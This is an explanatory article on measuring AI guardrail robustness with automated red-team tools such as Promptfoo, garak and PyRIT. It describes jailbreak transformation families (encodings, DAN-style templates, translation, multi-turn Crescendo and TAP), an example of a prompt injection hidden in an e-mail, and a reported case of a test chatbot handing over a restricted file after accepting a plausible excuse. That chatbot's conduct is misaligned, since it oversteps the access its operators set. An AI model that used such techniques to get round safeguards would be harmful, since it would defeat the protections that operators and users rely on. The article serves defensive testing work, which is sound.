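# Testing AI guardrails with automated jailbreak variants: what the results measure and where they mislead

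## Guardrails and bypass tests

A guardrail is a component outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or planned actions and can block them while the system is running. Companies that build chatbots and agents on large language models, the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT, use guardrails to catch harmful requests, leaks of private data and unwanted actions. A bypass test measures how well a guardrail does this under attack. The tester sends the system a prompt designed to elicit one specific unwanted behaviour, usually in several rewritten forms, and records whether the behaviour occurs.

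*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guardrails, describes a guardrail's check as a function that returns either allow or block. If it returns block, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the model's response.

Developers also train the model itself to decline certain requests. To the user, such a refusal can look the same as a block by a separate guardrail. An engineer, however, can run the guardrail alone. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a manual for an open-source guardrail library, describes one endpoint that checks a message against the guardrail without calling the model, and another that runs the input checks, then the model, then the output checks. Having both protections is safer than having one, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its guide to attacks on machine learning that a detection model's failures may be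 correlated with those of the model it monitors.

### Where a guardrail sits

Guardrails are most commonly placed directly before or directly after the model. An input guardrail checks the user's prompt and can stop it before the model generates anything. An output guardrail checks the response and can stop harmful text whatever prompt produced it, but it has to wait for the model to finish. Wang and colleagues found that the same detector added more delay when placed after the model than before it. Their survey also includes detectors that read a model's internal states while it generates. These detectors need access to those states, which mostly limits them to open models.

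An agent, a system in which the model can call tools such as a search engine or an e-mail account, has more places to check. Microsoft's Foundry documentation lists four intervention points for guardrails: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the content the tool returns, and the final output. The two tool points were still in preview in June 2026. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, which covers the NeMo Guardrails library, lists a single stage for tool calls and their results, and adds one for retrieved documents and one for the course of the conversation.

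A guardrail can only stop the traffic that it checks. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose guardrail scans for violent content in the user's input and the final output, but not in tool calls or tool responses. Violent content in those calls and responses is not scanned, even if the underlying model's guardrail covers them, because the agent's guardrail overrides the model's. Similarly, an output guardrail on an e-mail agent could block the closing message to the user after the agent had already sent the e-mail.

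### One test from start to finish

Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant that can look up customer records. The failure mode, or specific unwanted behaviour under test, is that the assistant gives a customer's phone number to a stranger. The probe, or base prompt, is a plain request for the number. A variant is a rewritten probe with the same aim but a different form, such as a translation into another language or a version with synonyms for the key words.

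The variant goes first to the guardrail. If the guardrail allows it, the model produces a response, which an output guardrail may also check. A judge then decides whether the failure mode has occurred, and the testing tool records a pass or a fail. The judge can be a rule, a classifier, another language model or a person. *AI security testing*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, uses an almost identical case with a very simple judge that searches the response for any series of digits. This rule would also flag an order number, and other judges make errors too.

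One run of one prompt is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. For this reason, garak, an open-source tool for finding unwanted model outputs, collects several responses to each prompt, according to its *FAQ*. Garak uses "probe" more broadly, to mean a module that sends a whole set of prompts.

Results also depend on where testers send the prompts. OWASP advises sending attacks to the system's own interface, with the filters, model versions, tools and permissions used in production. Sending prompts straight to the model leaves the guardrail untested. Promptfoo, which makes a red-team tool (a program that attacks a system on its owner's behalf), shows how to test a guardrail service alone. This gives a direct count of the prompts the guardrail lets through, but without a model's responses to judge, the tester cannot tell which of those prompts would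 have caused harm.

### Block, bypass, breach and pass

A block occurs when the guardrail stops a variant or the resulting response or action. A bypass occurs when the guardrail lets the variant through. A breach occurs when the failure mode appears in the system's output or actions. A pass is a test in which the judge recorded no breach, whatever the reason.

For an input guardrail, Wang and colleagues write the condition for a successful attack as

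Assess(prompt) = allow **and** Judge(response) = true

and for an output guardrail they put the response in the first half as well. Both halves have to hold. An attack that gets past the guardrail and then comes to nothing is a pass, as the phone-number example shows:

| What happens | Guardrail | Breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guardrail stops the request | Block | No | Pass |
| The guardrail lets the request through and the model declines it | Bypass | No | Pass |
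| The guardrail lets the request through and the model, misreading it, gives the shop's address | Bypass | No | Pass |
| The guardrail lets the request through and the model gives the number | Bypass | Yes | Fail |

Three of these four tests are passes, and the guardrail earned only one of them.

The same thing happens in published results. Wang and colleagues report two figures for each guardrail: the share of attacks that got past it, and the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of prompts that ended in a breach. In one test they sent 315 harmful prompts in Bengali to systems with Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, in front of the model. Prompt Guard let all 315 through. Yet the ASR was 4.4% for Llama-3-8B and 25.4% for Vicuna-13b, so about 301 and 235 prompts, respectively, did not end in a breach. Each model's ASR was the same with no guardrail at all. Someone who saw only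 the 4.4% might wrongly credit Prompt Guard with the low rate.

These are old models, and the paper does not explain why the remaining prompts failed. The models may have refused or misunderstood the Bengali. They may also have given partly harmful answers, since the judge scored responses from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a breach. The paper tested three detectors both before and after the model. For these detectors, the two figures are always equal when the detector runs after the model. That fits the paper's definition, under which an attack gets past an output guardrail only when the guardrail misses harmful content in the response.

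Some guardrails only flag suspicious content and deliver it anyway, while others block it. Microsoft offers both options for models, "annotate" and "annotate and block". *Guardrails*, Promptfoo's page on how its tool records these signals, warns that a flag doesn't prove the content was blocked. An optional setting in the tool counts every flagged attack as a pass, overriding the judge. If the guardrail only detects, the tool can then report a pass even though the unsafe response reached the user. When nothing is flagged, the judge alone decides, so a test can pass because the model refused, even if the guardrail did nothing.

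### Why testers use variants

If a guardrail blocks a plain request for a phone number, the tester learns only that it catches that wording. Testers go further because, according to OWASP, an attack can fail when the model or an outside detector recognises it as malicious, and changing the words, encoding or formatting may be enough to avoid detection. OWASP describes trying these changes as essentially an evasion test of the detection mechanisms.

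NIST uses the term "mismatched generalization" to explain how this happens in the model. Safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the training that gave the model its abilities, so the model can interpret some forms of a request that it never learned to refuse. A guardrail that uses a classifier seems open to the same problem, since the classifier's own training data is limited. A variant is dangerous if the guardrail fails to interpret it but the model still can.

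The benchmark by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of the size of the effect, because it applied several attack methods to the same 100 harmful instructions. With Llama-3-8B as the model, Prompt Guard let through none of the attacks from LLM-Fuzzer, which mutates human-written templates, and 94% of those from DrAttack, which splits a request into less suspicious pieces. WildGuard, another classifier, let through none and 50% respectively when it checked the input. The attacks differed in more than form, since the researchers tailored the DrAttack prompts to the model and gave every guardrail the same ones, whereas LLM-Fuzzer adapted its prompts to each guardrail. But adaptation is unlikely to explain the gap, because it ought to help an attacker, and both guardrails stopped every LLM-Fuzzer attack.

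Resistance to variants measures how much effort an attacker needs to mislead the detector, and OWASP writes that this "has a limited impact on the estimated risk". Tools that generate variants are easy to get, so a guardrail that withstands some of them mainly keeps out people who are playing around. That may be enough if the worst outcome is an embarrassing screenshot. Where the harm would be severe, under the guidance, a system should withstand attackers who put in deliberate effort.

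### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an attack by the user. NIST defines it as a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on the model's output, for example by making the model answer a request it would normally refuse. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the system will read, such as a web page, an e-mail or a file. This is possible because a language model takes in data and instructions through the same channel. The user is often the victim. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's e-mail when one of the messages contains an instruction to forward private files to a stranger.

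Sources name these attacks differently. NIST calls the hidden-instruction attack *indirect prompt injection* and some attacks by the user *direct prompt injection*. OWASP includes jailbreak attempts among the inputs for a prompt injection test. A reported rate for "prompt injection" may therefore refer to attacks by the user or to attacks through hidden instructions.

A good result against jailbreaks does not show that a guardrail will also perform well against injection, even though the techniques overlap and hidden text can itself contain a jailbreak. A guardrail that checks only the user's message will miss an instruction inside an attached document, so OWASP tells testers to deliver such attacks by the route that untrusted data takes into the system, which may require a special testing interface. An injected instruction also need not look harmful. "Forward this file" is an ordinary request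 from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email, so a harmful-content detector may not flag it. Microsoft lists user prompt attacks and indirect attacks as separate risks in its guardrail settings.

Wang and colleagues provide a little direct evidence on transfer. They gave 203 prompt injection samples to guardrails that run on language models and that they had already tested against jailbreaks. None of the samples made a guardrail abandon its checking and follow the injected instruction, but the guardrails' ability to filter the samples out was "modest at best". The study tested whether guardrails recognise injected text, so it does not show how a complete agent would behave if such text arrived through one of its tools.

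### Three views of the results

People who work on these tests disagree about what the results are worth. Some think a fixed suite, a set of variants the tester chooses in advance, is useful because it finds guardrails that fail against known attacks and a team can rerun it after every change to the system. The OWASP procedure is largely of this kind. Testers collect attacks, add variations and rerun the tests at least before deployment.

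Others hold that only an adaptive test, which uses the system's responses to choose the next variant, can show robustness. A real attacker who fails with every variant on a list will try others. NIST says more generally that a defence has to work against unforeseen attacks, and that the researchers who propose one should also try to break it.

The remaining view is that a success rate means little until the tester has defined its terms, including what counts as an attempt, what counts as a breach and who the attacker is. garak's guidance to users is that scores from different probes cannot be meaningfully compared. NIST similarly describes the results of research on defences as "routinely incomparable" because the papers do not share assumptions and methods.

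## How one probe becomes many variants

Fan-out is the step in which a red-team tool generates several variants from each probe. The tester picks the failure modes and the transformations, the rules or processes that turn a probe into a variant. The tool then writes the prompts and runs the tests. Settings that look minor, such as when an attack stops or whether the original prompts stay in the run, can change the reported success rate even if the guardrail stays the same.

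### Three tools and their owners

Promptfoo, garak and PyRIT are open-source tools that generate variants in this way, and all three now belong to large technology companies. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, subject to closing conditions. Promptfoo's code page now describes it as "part of OpenAI", and the tool has kept its open-source licence. The *garak* reference manual carries NVIDIA's copyright notice, and Microsoft owns PyRIT.

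According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, a single setting determines which model both writes the attacks and grades the results. The default is GPT-5, made by OpenAI, Promptfoo's new owner. Someone who used the defaults to compare an OpenAI model with a competitor's would therefore be relying on OpenAI for the tool, the attacker and the judge. This doesn't show that the results are biased, and users can choose another model, but any report of the results should name the model used.

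The tools also share parts. IBM's *ARES Strategies* describes a fourth tool, ARES, which takes 13 encodings from garak and a multi-turn attack called Crescendo from PyRIT. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* documents PyRIT's encoding tests, which were inspired by garak. A guardrail that passes the encoding tests in garak, PyRIT and ARES may therefore have handled much the same transformations three times.

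### From failure mode to recorded result

Promptfoo uses plugins to write probes and strategies to transform them, which separates the content of a request from the way it is presented. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* gives a total of 157 plugins in six categories, including brand protection, legal compliance and security.

For the customer-service assistant that can look up phone numbers, a test would run as follows:

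1. The tester describes the assistant's purpose and selects a plugin for privacy leaks.
2. The plugin writes probes to suit that purpose, five by default.
3. Each strategy makes variants of those probes.
4. The tool sends the originals and the variants to the assistant.
5. A grader, which is Promptfoo's name for a judge, decides whether each response leaks private data.

The question for the grader stays the same throughout, so the tester can compare results for the same request in different forms.

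In garak, each prompt in a probe module becomes an "attempt". A component called a buff creates new attempts from a list of existing ones. The developers of garak recommend storing the original attempt's ID with each new one, so that an analyst can trace a variant to its source. Garak calls the repeated responses to each prompt "generations", and detectors score them. According to garak's *Reporting*, responses that a detector cannot score are counted separately and left out of the total used to calculate the success rate.

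The current documentation describes buffs that encode prompts in Base64 or character codes, convert them to lower case, paraphrase them with a small language model, or translate them into low-resource languages (those with little training data). The translation buff uses DeepL, a commercial translation service.

PyRIT's transformations are called converters. One file, Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.scenario.scenarios.garak.encoding*, loads separate converters for Base64, Morse code, leetspeak (numbers and symbols in place of letters) and other encodings. The tools use different words for similar parts:

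| Part of the process | Promptfoo | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of probes | Plugin | Probe | Seed prompt |
| Transformation | Strategy | Buff | Converter |
| Judge | Grader | Detector | Scorer |

The match is loose in places because garak also puts some encodings inside its probes. These probes give the model encoded text and try to make it produce the original. In Promptfoo, Base64 is a strategy that can encode any plugin's request. A "successful Base64 attack" in garak might therefore mean that the model decoded and repeated a string, while in Promptfoo it might mean that the assistant gave away a phone number. The two success rates measure different failures even though the encoding is the same.

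### Families of transformation

Transformations differ in what they change about the probe:

- Encodings and character changes keep the words but alter how they are written, for example in Morse code or with look-alike letters from another alphabet.
- Fixed templates wrap the probe in a ready-made text that people already know as a jailbreak.
- Paraphrase and translation keep the meaning and change the wording or the language.
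- Random perturbation makes small arbitrary edits, sometimes to a single character, and relies on sending many versions.
- Chained transformations apply two or more changes in order, each to the output of the one before.
- Model-guided rewriting gives the probe to an attacker model, which revises it after seeing how the target responds.
- Multi-turn conversation spreads the request over several messages, often starting with a harmless one.

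A tool can prepare encodings, templates and paraphrases before the test, so two guardrails can receive identical prompts. If an attacker model instead writes prompts during the test in reaction to the target, the two guardrails will usually receive different prompts, and a difference between their scores could come from the guardrails or from the prompts.

Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* divides single-turn strategies into "static" ones, which follow a set pattern and need no attacker model, and "dynamic" ones. The dynamic group includes some strategies that are not adaptive, such as Best-of-N, which tries many variations in parallel and so can't use the result of one to shape another. Long conversations can also be non-adaptive. Strands Agents, a software kit for building and testing agents, includes scripted attacks that send fixed templates whatever the target replies.

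### Counting the tests

Suppose a tester selects eight Promptfoo plugins and keeps the default of five tests for each. This gives 40 probes. If the tester keeps the originals and applies six transformations, each of which makes one variant per probe, the count is

tests = probes × (1 + transformations) = 40 × (1 + 6) = 280

The 1 stands for the original form. If the tool then collects five generations for every prompt,

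responses = tests × generations = 280 × 5 = 1,400

Of these, 200 are responses to the original probes and 1,200 are responses to variants. Each of the seven forms accounts for 200.

Other settings multiply the total further. Promptfoo generates a separate set of tests for each language, so running the same plan in English, Spanish and French would produce 840 tests and 4,200 responses. It also creates separate tests for each "context", such as an ordinary customer and an administrator, so using two contexts would double the responses to 8,400.

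The number of judgements can be larger than the number of responses. In garak's summary for each technique and intent, one response scored by two detectors counts as two evaluations. If two detectors scored each of the original 1,400 responses, they would appear as 2,800 evaluations, although the target had answered no additional prompts.

All these totals come from 40 underlying requests, each written in seven forms. A guardrail may stop all seven forms of a request or let them all through, depending on whether it recognises the topic. The 280 results are therefore less varied than results from 280 unrelated requests would be.

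Model-guided attacks may send many more prompts than the number of results suggests. If an attack can try up to ten versions of each probe, 40 results may represent anywhere from 40 to 400 prompts sent to the target. Multi-turn tests have the same problem, since one conversation counts as one test however many messages it contains. Reports from garak partly account for repeated attempts with hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a prompt produces a breach.

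### Why the original probe stays in

The original probe is a control. Suppose ten of the 40 Base64 variants lead the assistant to reveal a phone number. If none of the original requests did so, the encoding probably caused the leaks. If the same ten requests also worked in plain English, the assistant has a more basic problem, and teaching the guardrail to decode Base64 would not solve it.

Leaving out the original probes can also hide a failure completely. If an assistant reveals phone numbers to anyone who asks plainly but can't read Base64, a test with only Base64 variants would record 40 passes.

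Promptfoo includes the original probes by default, through a strategy called "basic". Testers can switch it off, and Promptfoo's *Basic Strategy* suggests doing so to focus on the other strategies or run fewer tests. In the example above, switching it off removes only 40 of 280 tests, but it also changes the attack success rate. If 24 variants and no originals ended in a breach, the rate would be 8.6% (24/280) with the originals and 10% (24/240) without them. According to *What is a Red Teaming Strategy?*, Galtea's commercial testing platform treats the original as the baseline and does not let testers deselect it.

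The control also helps check the judge. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* recommends running the prompts without any attack first. If many already count as successes, it argues, the test is measuring bad labels or a poorly matched grading rule. Its example is prompts worded as "can you…" questions, which a model may answer with harmless general information that some judges will count as a breach. A high baseline could also mean that the system is unsafe, so somebody has to read the responses to find out which.

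A fair control also needs as many attempts as the attack. Imagine a request that succeeds 10% of the time in its original form, and a rewriting method that has no effect at all but tries ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If a probe succeeds 10% of the time, and a method turns it into ten variants that work no better than the original, at least one variant will succeed about 65% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. The method would then seem to raise the success rate from 10% to 65%. Sending the original ten times would also give about 65%, showing that the whole increase comes from repetition.

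### Which probes get which transformations

Promptfoo applies every strategy to all the probes by default, but a tester can limit a strategy to certain plugins. If the tester limited two of the six transformations to 20 probes each, the run would contain 240 tests: 40 originals, 160 variants from the four unrestricted transformations and 40 from the restricted two. The restricted transformations would have less influence on the overall rate. Comparing them with the others would also be risky. A transformation tried only on privacy probes might look weak simply because the assistant protects private data well.

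Length limits can remove variants unintentionally. Promptfoo lets testers cap the length of each message and discards transformed prompts that exceed the cap. A plain English probe of 150 characters grows to 200 in Base64 and 300 in hexadecimal, which uses two characters for each ordinary letter. A cap of 280 characters would keep the Base64 version and discard the hexadecimal one. The hexadecimal tests would then contain only the shorter probes, so the rates for the two encodings would no longer cover the same requests. Excluding the longer prompts may still be realistic if the real application has the same limit.

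Galtea spreads its maximum number of tests across the combinations of threat and strategy, though some strategies may not work with some threats. Eight threats in seven forms make 56 combinations. If a tester set the maximum at 112 and the tool divided the tests evenly, each combination would get two tests instead of the five in the earlier example. The report would list just as many transformations, with less than half as much evidence for each.

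### Chained transformations

Promptfoo's *Layer Strategy* describes how the tool applies transformations in sequence and uses only the final step's output as tests. A chain that translates 40 probes and then encodes them would produce 40 tests, all both translated and encoded. The run would not include variants that were only translated or only encoded unless the tester requested them separately.

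This makes a breach harder to explain. The translation alone might have gotten past the guardrail, or the attack might have needed both steps. Promptfoo advises testing each step individually before combining them, which would help tell these cases apart. But it also advises against using a strategy both on its own and in a chain within the same configuration, because this adds redundant tests. Measuring what each step contributes may therefore take two runs.

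If a step in a chain fails, Promptfoo records the error, skips the step and continues, so a variant from a three-step chain may have gone through only two steps. If a step produces no tests, the remaining steps have nothing to work on. Testers can catch both problems by checking the error log and the number of prompts at the end of the chain.

The order of transformations also matters. In Promptfoo, an attacker model has to come first, and any conversion to audio or images has to come last. Promptfoo warns that encoding a probe before giving it to the attacker model can corrupt the model's goal. When the attacker model comes first, the tool can transform each message the model writes before sending it.

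### Early stopping and attempt budgets

By default, Promptfoo's main dynamic strategies make several attempts at a probe. They stop when one produces a harmful output or when the attack reaches its limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. IBM describes a similar process for TAP, in which an attacker model keeps refining a prompt until one version succeeds. TAP also removes weak candidates before sending them, so it can generate more prompts than the target receives.

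Stopping early saves money, and one success is enough to show that a breach is possible, but it gives little indication of how often the breach would happen. If an attack succeeds against one assistant on its second attempt and against another on its ninth, both results count as one breach. Testers could preserve the difference by recording the number of attempts. They could also resend each successful prompt several times to see whether it works reliably or worked once by chance.

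A pass also depends on the token budget. It means that the attack had not succeeded when its tokens ran out, and a larger budget might have produced a breach. If the target's responses count toward the budget, an assistant that gives long answers could face fewer attempts than one that gives short answers, and so look safer even if its guardrail is no better.

The rule that stops an attack may differ from the judge that scores it. Strands Agents uses a lightweight check during the attack and a separate model to judge the whole conversation at the end. If the lightweight check wrongly detects a success, the attack could end with several turns unused, and the final judge could then record a pass.

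Multi-turn attacks can also leave failed attempts out of the conversation. Crescendo can remove a message that the target refused and try another from the same point. Strands Agents' *Reading the report* explains that the turn count includes only the turns the attack kept, and that removed turns are counted separately. A six-turn breach might therefore have involved four refusals as well, so judging how much the target resisted requires both counts.

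Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* notes that an attacker model with strong safety training may refuse to write the harmful prompt. If the tool sent this refusal to the target, the target would reply harmlessly, and the test could wrongly count that reply as a success for the guardrail. The tool therefore checks each message before sending it and stops if the attacker has refused. It reports the attack as an error unless the judge has already found a breach.

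### Promptfoo's cost and success figures

Promptfoo describes static strategies as cheap to run but "easy to detect and often patched" in the underlying models. It says that dynamic strategies have higher success rates and cost more, and that multi-turn strategies have the highest success rates of all. The same guide gives each strategy a cost and an "ASR increase". These are some of the figures:

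| Strategy | Cost | Published "ASR increase" |
|---|---|---|
| camelCase, emoji smuggling | Low | 0–5% |
| Base64, Morse code, look-alike letters | Low | 20–30% |
| Fixed jailbreak templates | Low | 20–30% |
| Best-of-N | High | 40–60% |
| Composite jailbreaks | Medium | 60–80% |
| Iterative rewriting, tree-based search | High | 60–80% |
| Crescendo, GOAT and Hydra (multi-turn) | High | 70–90% |
| Mischievous user (multi-turn) | High | 10–20% |
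| GCG (gradient-based search) | High | 0–10% |

The ranges broadly support Promptfoo's description, but GCG and the mischievous user have lower success rates than Base64 even though both are expensive. The guide also gives 50–70% for "retry", but that figure is not comparable with the others because retry reruns tests that the system has already failed.

Promptfoo gives no baseline for any of these ranges. The column heading has an asterisk, but no note explains it, and the guide doesn't identify the target system, set of probes or judge. It is also unclear whether the ranges are in percentage points or are relative increases. If 4% of the original probes succeed, an increase of 20–30 percentage points would bring the rate to 24–34%, while a relative increase of 20–30% would bring it only to about 5%. If the 70–90% range is in percentage points, its upper end is impossible for any system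 where more than 10% of the original probes succeed, because the total would exceed 100%.

The missing details matter because, as Promptfoo's own *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* warns in a note on comparing results between tools, the attack success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts, the prompts and the judge. The ranges may help someone decide which strategies to try first, but they can't be used to predict how much a strategy will raise the success rate on a company's own system. To measure that, the company would have to run the original probes and the variants itself.

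A strategy's effect also seems to vary by model, which makes a single range per strategy doubtful. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. The success rate of multi-turn attacks was 55 percentage points higher than that of single-turn attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, but 35 points lower for Nova Lite. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 2.74% with single-turn attacks and 24.68% with multi-turn attacks, an increase that can be reported as about 22 percentage points or about 800%.

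## The case for fixed variant suites

People who build and use fixed variant suites value them for finding known weaknesses and for showing whether a change has made a system worse. They claim much less about what a good score means.

### Finding known failures cheaply

Garak's developers modelled it on Nmap, which sends packets across a network to find the machines and services on it. In the paper introducing garak, NVIDIA describes it as a framework for "finding holes". A network scanner doesn't have to behave like a skilled attacker to be useful, because the administrator can close any service it finds that shouldn't be open.

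Gupta (2026) makes the practical argument in *Jailbreaker*, which introduces a testing tool from his employer, the security company SpecterOps. After a team adds a guardrail, the model seems to behave better until a slightly different prompt brings back the same failure. Testing by hand makes it hard to tell whether the guardrail helped, because testers forget which prompt produced which response or accidentally change the target's settings between runs. Testing ten prompts with twenty techniques also takes 200 runs, even without repeats. A tool can send all of them unattended and keep the prompts, settings and responses together.

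### One breach proves a weakness

A confirmed breach shows that the system can fail in that way, even if a badly balanced set of probes distorts the success rate. garak's documentation gives the example of a jailbreak that works on one reply in five. A 20% success rate may look low, but an attacker who can retry has a working jailbreak. garak saves successful attempts in a separate file, so engineers can go straight to them.

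*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by the security company NVISO, shows why such examples are useful. NVISO built a deliberately vulnerable chatbot with tools for checking the weather, retrieving documents and sending e-mail. Ordinary users were allowed only the weather tool. In one Promptfoo test, the chatbot accepted a plausible excuse and returned what it presented as the contents of a restricted file. The application relied on the model to enforce permissions and had no code to check them. An engineer could add that check, which would block the request however it was worded, even in ways the suite didn't include.

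Someone still has to read the transcript, because the judge may be wrong. NVISO's initial pass rate was 93.33%, which fell to 86.66% after a manual review found one breach that the judge had missed. That one result moved the rate by almost seven points, so the run must have had about 15 tests. That is too few to estimate how often the chatbot fails, but two breaches are enough to show that its permissions don't work. How serious a breach is, and whether a real attacker could reach it, are separate questions.

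### NVIDIA's scan of a sample bot

NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports what happened when engineers ran garak against a sample application, the ABC bot, under four configurations. Each configuration kept the earlier protections and added one more:

1. The bare model had no added protection.
2. General instructions went into the model's prompt.
3. Dialogue rails refused unwanted topics.
4. Moderation rails used a language model to check inputs and outputs.

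The general instructions are not a guardrail in the sense used here, since they are part of the main model's prompt. The scores are protection rates, so higher is better. These are some of the main rows:

| Probe family | No protection | + instructions | + dialogue rails | + moderation rails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knownbadsignatures | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| malwaregen | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
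| leakreplay | 76.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| continuation | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| goodside | 32.2% | 32.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| dan | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |

The linked reports date from December 2023, and the bot ran on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the figures describe an obsolete system, but they still show what engineers can learn from a fixed suite. Nine of the twelve families reached 100% with all the protections in place. The scan also showed that adding general instructions made the bot do worse on the continuation probes, which try to get the model to complete a slur.

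The "dan" ("do anything now") row covers well-known templates that tell a model to play a character without restrictions. Its result is more surprising, because the bot's score fell from 61.3% to 52.7% when the engineers added moderation, so the most heavily protected version did worse than the one before it. NVIDIA does not explain the fall.

The fall may be partly chance, because the scores are based on few responses. NVIDIA's *garak run* (2023), the full report for the third configuration, shows that 61.3% is the plain average of 15 probe scores, with five responses to each prompt. Most of these probes had two detectors. A probe with one prompt and two detectors therefore gets ten judgements, and each failed one lowers the probe's score by ten points and the family average by two-thirds of a point. If the fourth configuration used the same 15 probes, the fall amounts to about 13 more failed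 judgements. One run of each configuration isn't enough to tell whether moderation did harm.

The averages also don't show which probes or detectors account for the failures, which is what an engineer would most want to know. In the third configuration, the goodside score of 66.7% came from two probes that the bot always passed and one that it always failed. One dan probe scored 50% because one detector passed every response and the other passed none. NVIDIA's summary table also omits the "glitch" family, which has a pass rate of 4.8% in the full report.

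### The newer scan on Llama 3.3

Martin (2026), in *docs*, proposed replacing these figures with a scan of the same bot on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in December 2024. NVIDIA had not yet accepted the change in March 2026. The preview of the revised *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* includes these rows:

| Probe family | No protection | + instructions | + dialogue rails | + moderation rails |
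|---|---|---|---|---|
| dan | 16% | 27% | 25% | 100% |
| grandma | 67% | 18% | 51% | 100% |
| encoding | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| promptinject | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| topic | 45% | 13% | 45% | 47% |
| tap | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% |

Full moderation brought 14 of the 16 families to 100%. General instructions lowered the score in 12 of them, including a 90-point drop in promptinject. NVIDIA does not explain this drop, so the next step would be to read the responses. The draft kept a sentence from the old page saying that dialogue rails alone give good protection. An automated review comment flagged that this contradicts the tap row, where the bot scored 0% with dialogue rails.

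The tap row shows that a fixed suite can expose a serious weakness without adapting its prompts to the target. The prompts come from TAP, an attack that keeps refining a prompt, but garak stores them in advance and sends them unchanged. Even with every protection switched on, the bot scored only 11%.

The dan scores of 52.7% in 2023 and 100% in the newer scan aren't comparable, so they don't show that protection against dan attacks improved. The newer scan tested a different model and used three dan probes instead of 15. It also reported the lower quartile of the probe scores, the value that separates the worst quarter from the rest, whereas the 2023 scan reported the mean. If a family has eight probes, and the system always passes seven and always fails one, the mean is 87.5% but the lower quartile is 100%. A family can therefore score 100% in the new table even if an attack in it succeeds.

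Martin also limited the table to families whose scores varied between configurations. The scan covered others, such as probes for false claims, but the table doesn't show whether the bot passed or failed them in every configuration. Neither scan tested whether the guardrails blocked legitimate requests.

### Keeping past breaches as tests

In software development, regression testing means rerunning saved tests to catch changes that break something that used to work. Strands Agents applies this to breaches. After a breach, the tester reads the conversation to find the weak point, changes the prompt, tool or guardrail, and runs the same cases again. The tester then keeps the breaching cases in the suite and reruns them after every later change.

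*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly proposes a small frozen suite that covers core tasks and previously observed failures. The suite would run automatically whenever a company changes the model version, the prompt templates or the way the system ranks retrieved documents, or makes a major update to the documents themselves. The tester checks the new responses for broken constraints, such as weaker refusals or more leaks of sensitive data, but doesn't require them to match the old ones word for word.

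The tests should stay the same between versions. Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* warns that newly generated tests introduce variation that "can mask or simulate drift". It suggests running the existing tests every day and generating new ones every week or month to keep up with current attacks.

However, a saved suite may not include the exact messages sent to the agent. Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart* explains how to save a suite's attack goals and strategies in a file and replay the suite later against a freshly built agent. With a strategy such as Crescendo, the attacker model generates new messages on each run, so a case can change from breach to pass simply because a new message is less effective. To keep the test fixed, a team would have to save the original messages and resend them, even though the later ones might no longer fit the agent's replies.

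Testers also need to compare results test by test, because improvements can cancel out regressions in the overall score. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example from outside security, a model that judges whether the events in a video are physically possible. The researchers fixed a fault in the testing software and left the model and videos unchanged. The fix changed 41 of 2,024 verdicts, but accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Of the 506 tests built from the 2,024 verdicts, six got better and five got worse. A guardrail team that updates its judge or its red-team tool could see similar changes without changing the guardrail.

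A limit on the overall attack success rate can miss even a large increase in breaches. Promptfoo's sample script blocks deployment if the rate exceeds 15%, which would allow up to 42 breaches in the 280-test run described earlier. Breaches could rise from 10 in one version to 40 in the next, and the script would still allow deployment.

### Reruns when outputs are random

Unlike an ordinary software test, a test of a language model may give different results even when nothing has changed. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes a regression testing method for agents, therefore defines a regression as a statistically significant fall in quality rather than a single changed result.

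Suppose a variant causes a breach 20% of the time. A team changes the guardrail, sends the variant five more times and sees no breach. If the change had done nothing, and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result would be

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

With 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. Five clean attempts are therefore weak evidence that a fix works, although a single breach would show that it had failed. garak can calculate confidence intervals only for results with at least 30 samples, so a single prompt with five responses doesn't get one.

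Random outputs also create false alarms. If 20 variants in a suite each succeed half the time, about ten of them will give a different result on a second run of the same system. The simplest way to measure how many results change by chance is to run the old version twice before testing the new one.

The direction of the changes helps too. If an update has no effect, a test that changes is equally likely to go from pass to breach or from breach to pass. The chance that six changed tests all go the same way is

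2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%

Six new breaches and no new passes would therefore be fairly good evidence that something had changed. If the guardrail was the only difference, the update is the likely cause. The calculation treats the tests as independent, but six variants of one probe may not be.

### How retained failures bias the rate

A collection of past breaches is a biased sample because it includes only attacks that once succeeded. Suppose 200 new tests produce 10 breaches, a rate of 5%. If the team adds 50 old breaches, 30 of which still work, the rate rises to 40 out of 250, or 16%, although the system hasn't changed. If the team then fixes those 30 without improving the results of the new tests, the rate drops to 10 out of 250, or 4%, which is lower than the rate for the new tests alone. The overall rate will keep falling as the team adds more cases it has already fixed.

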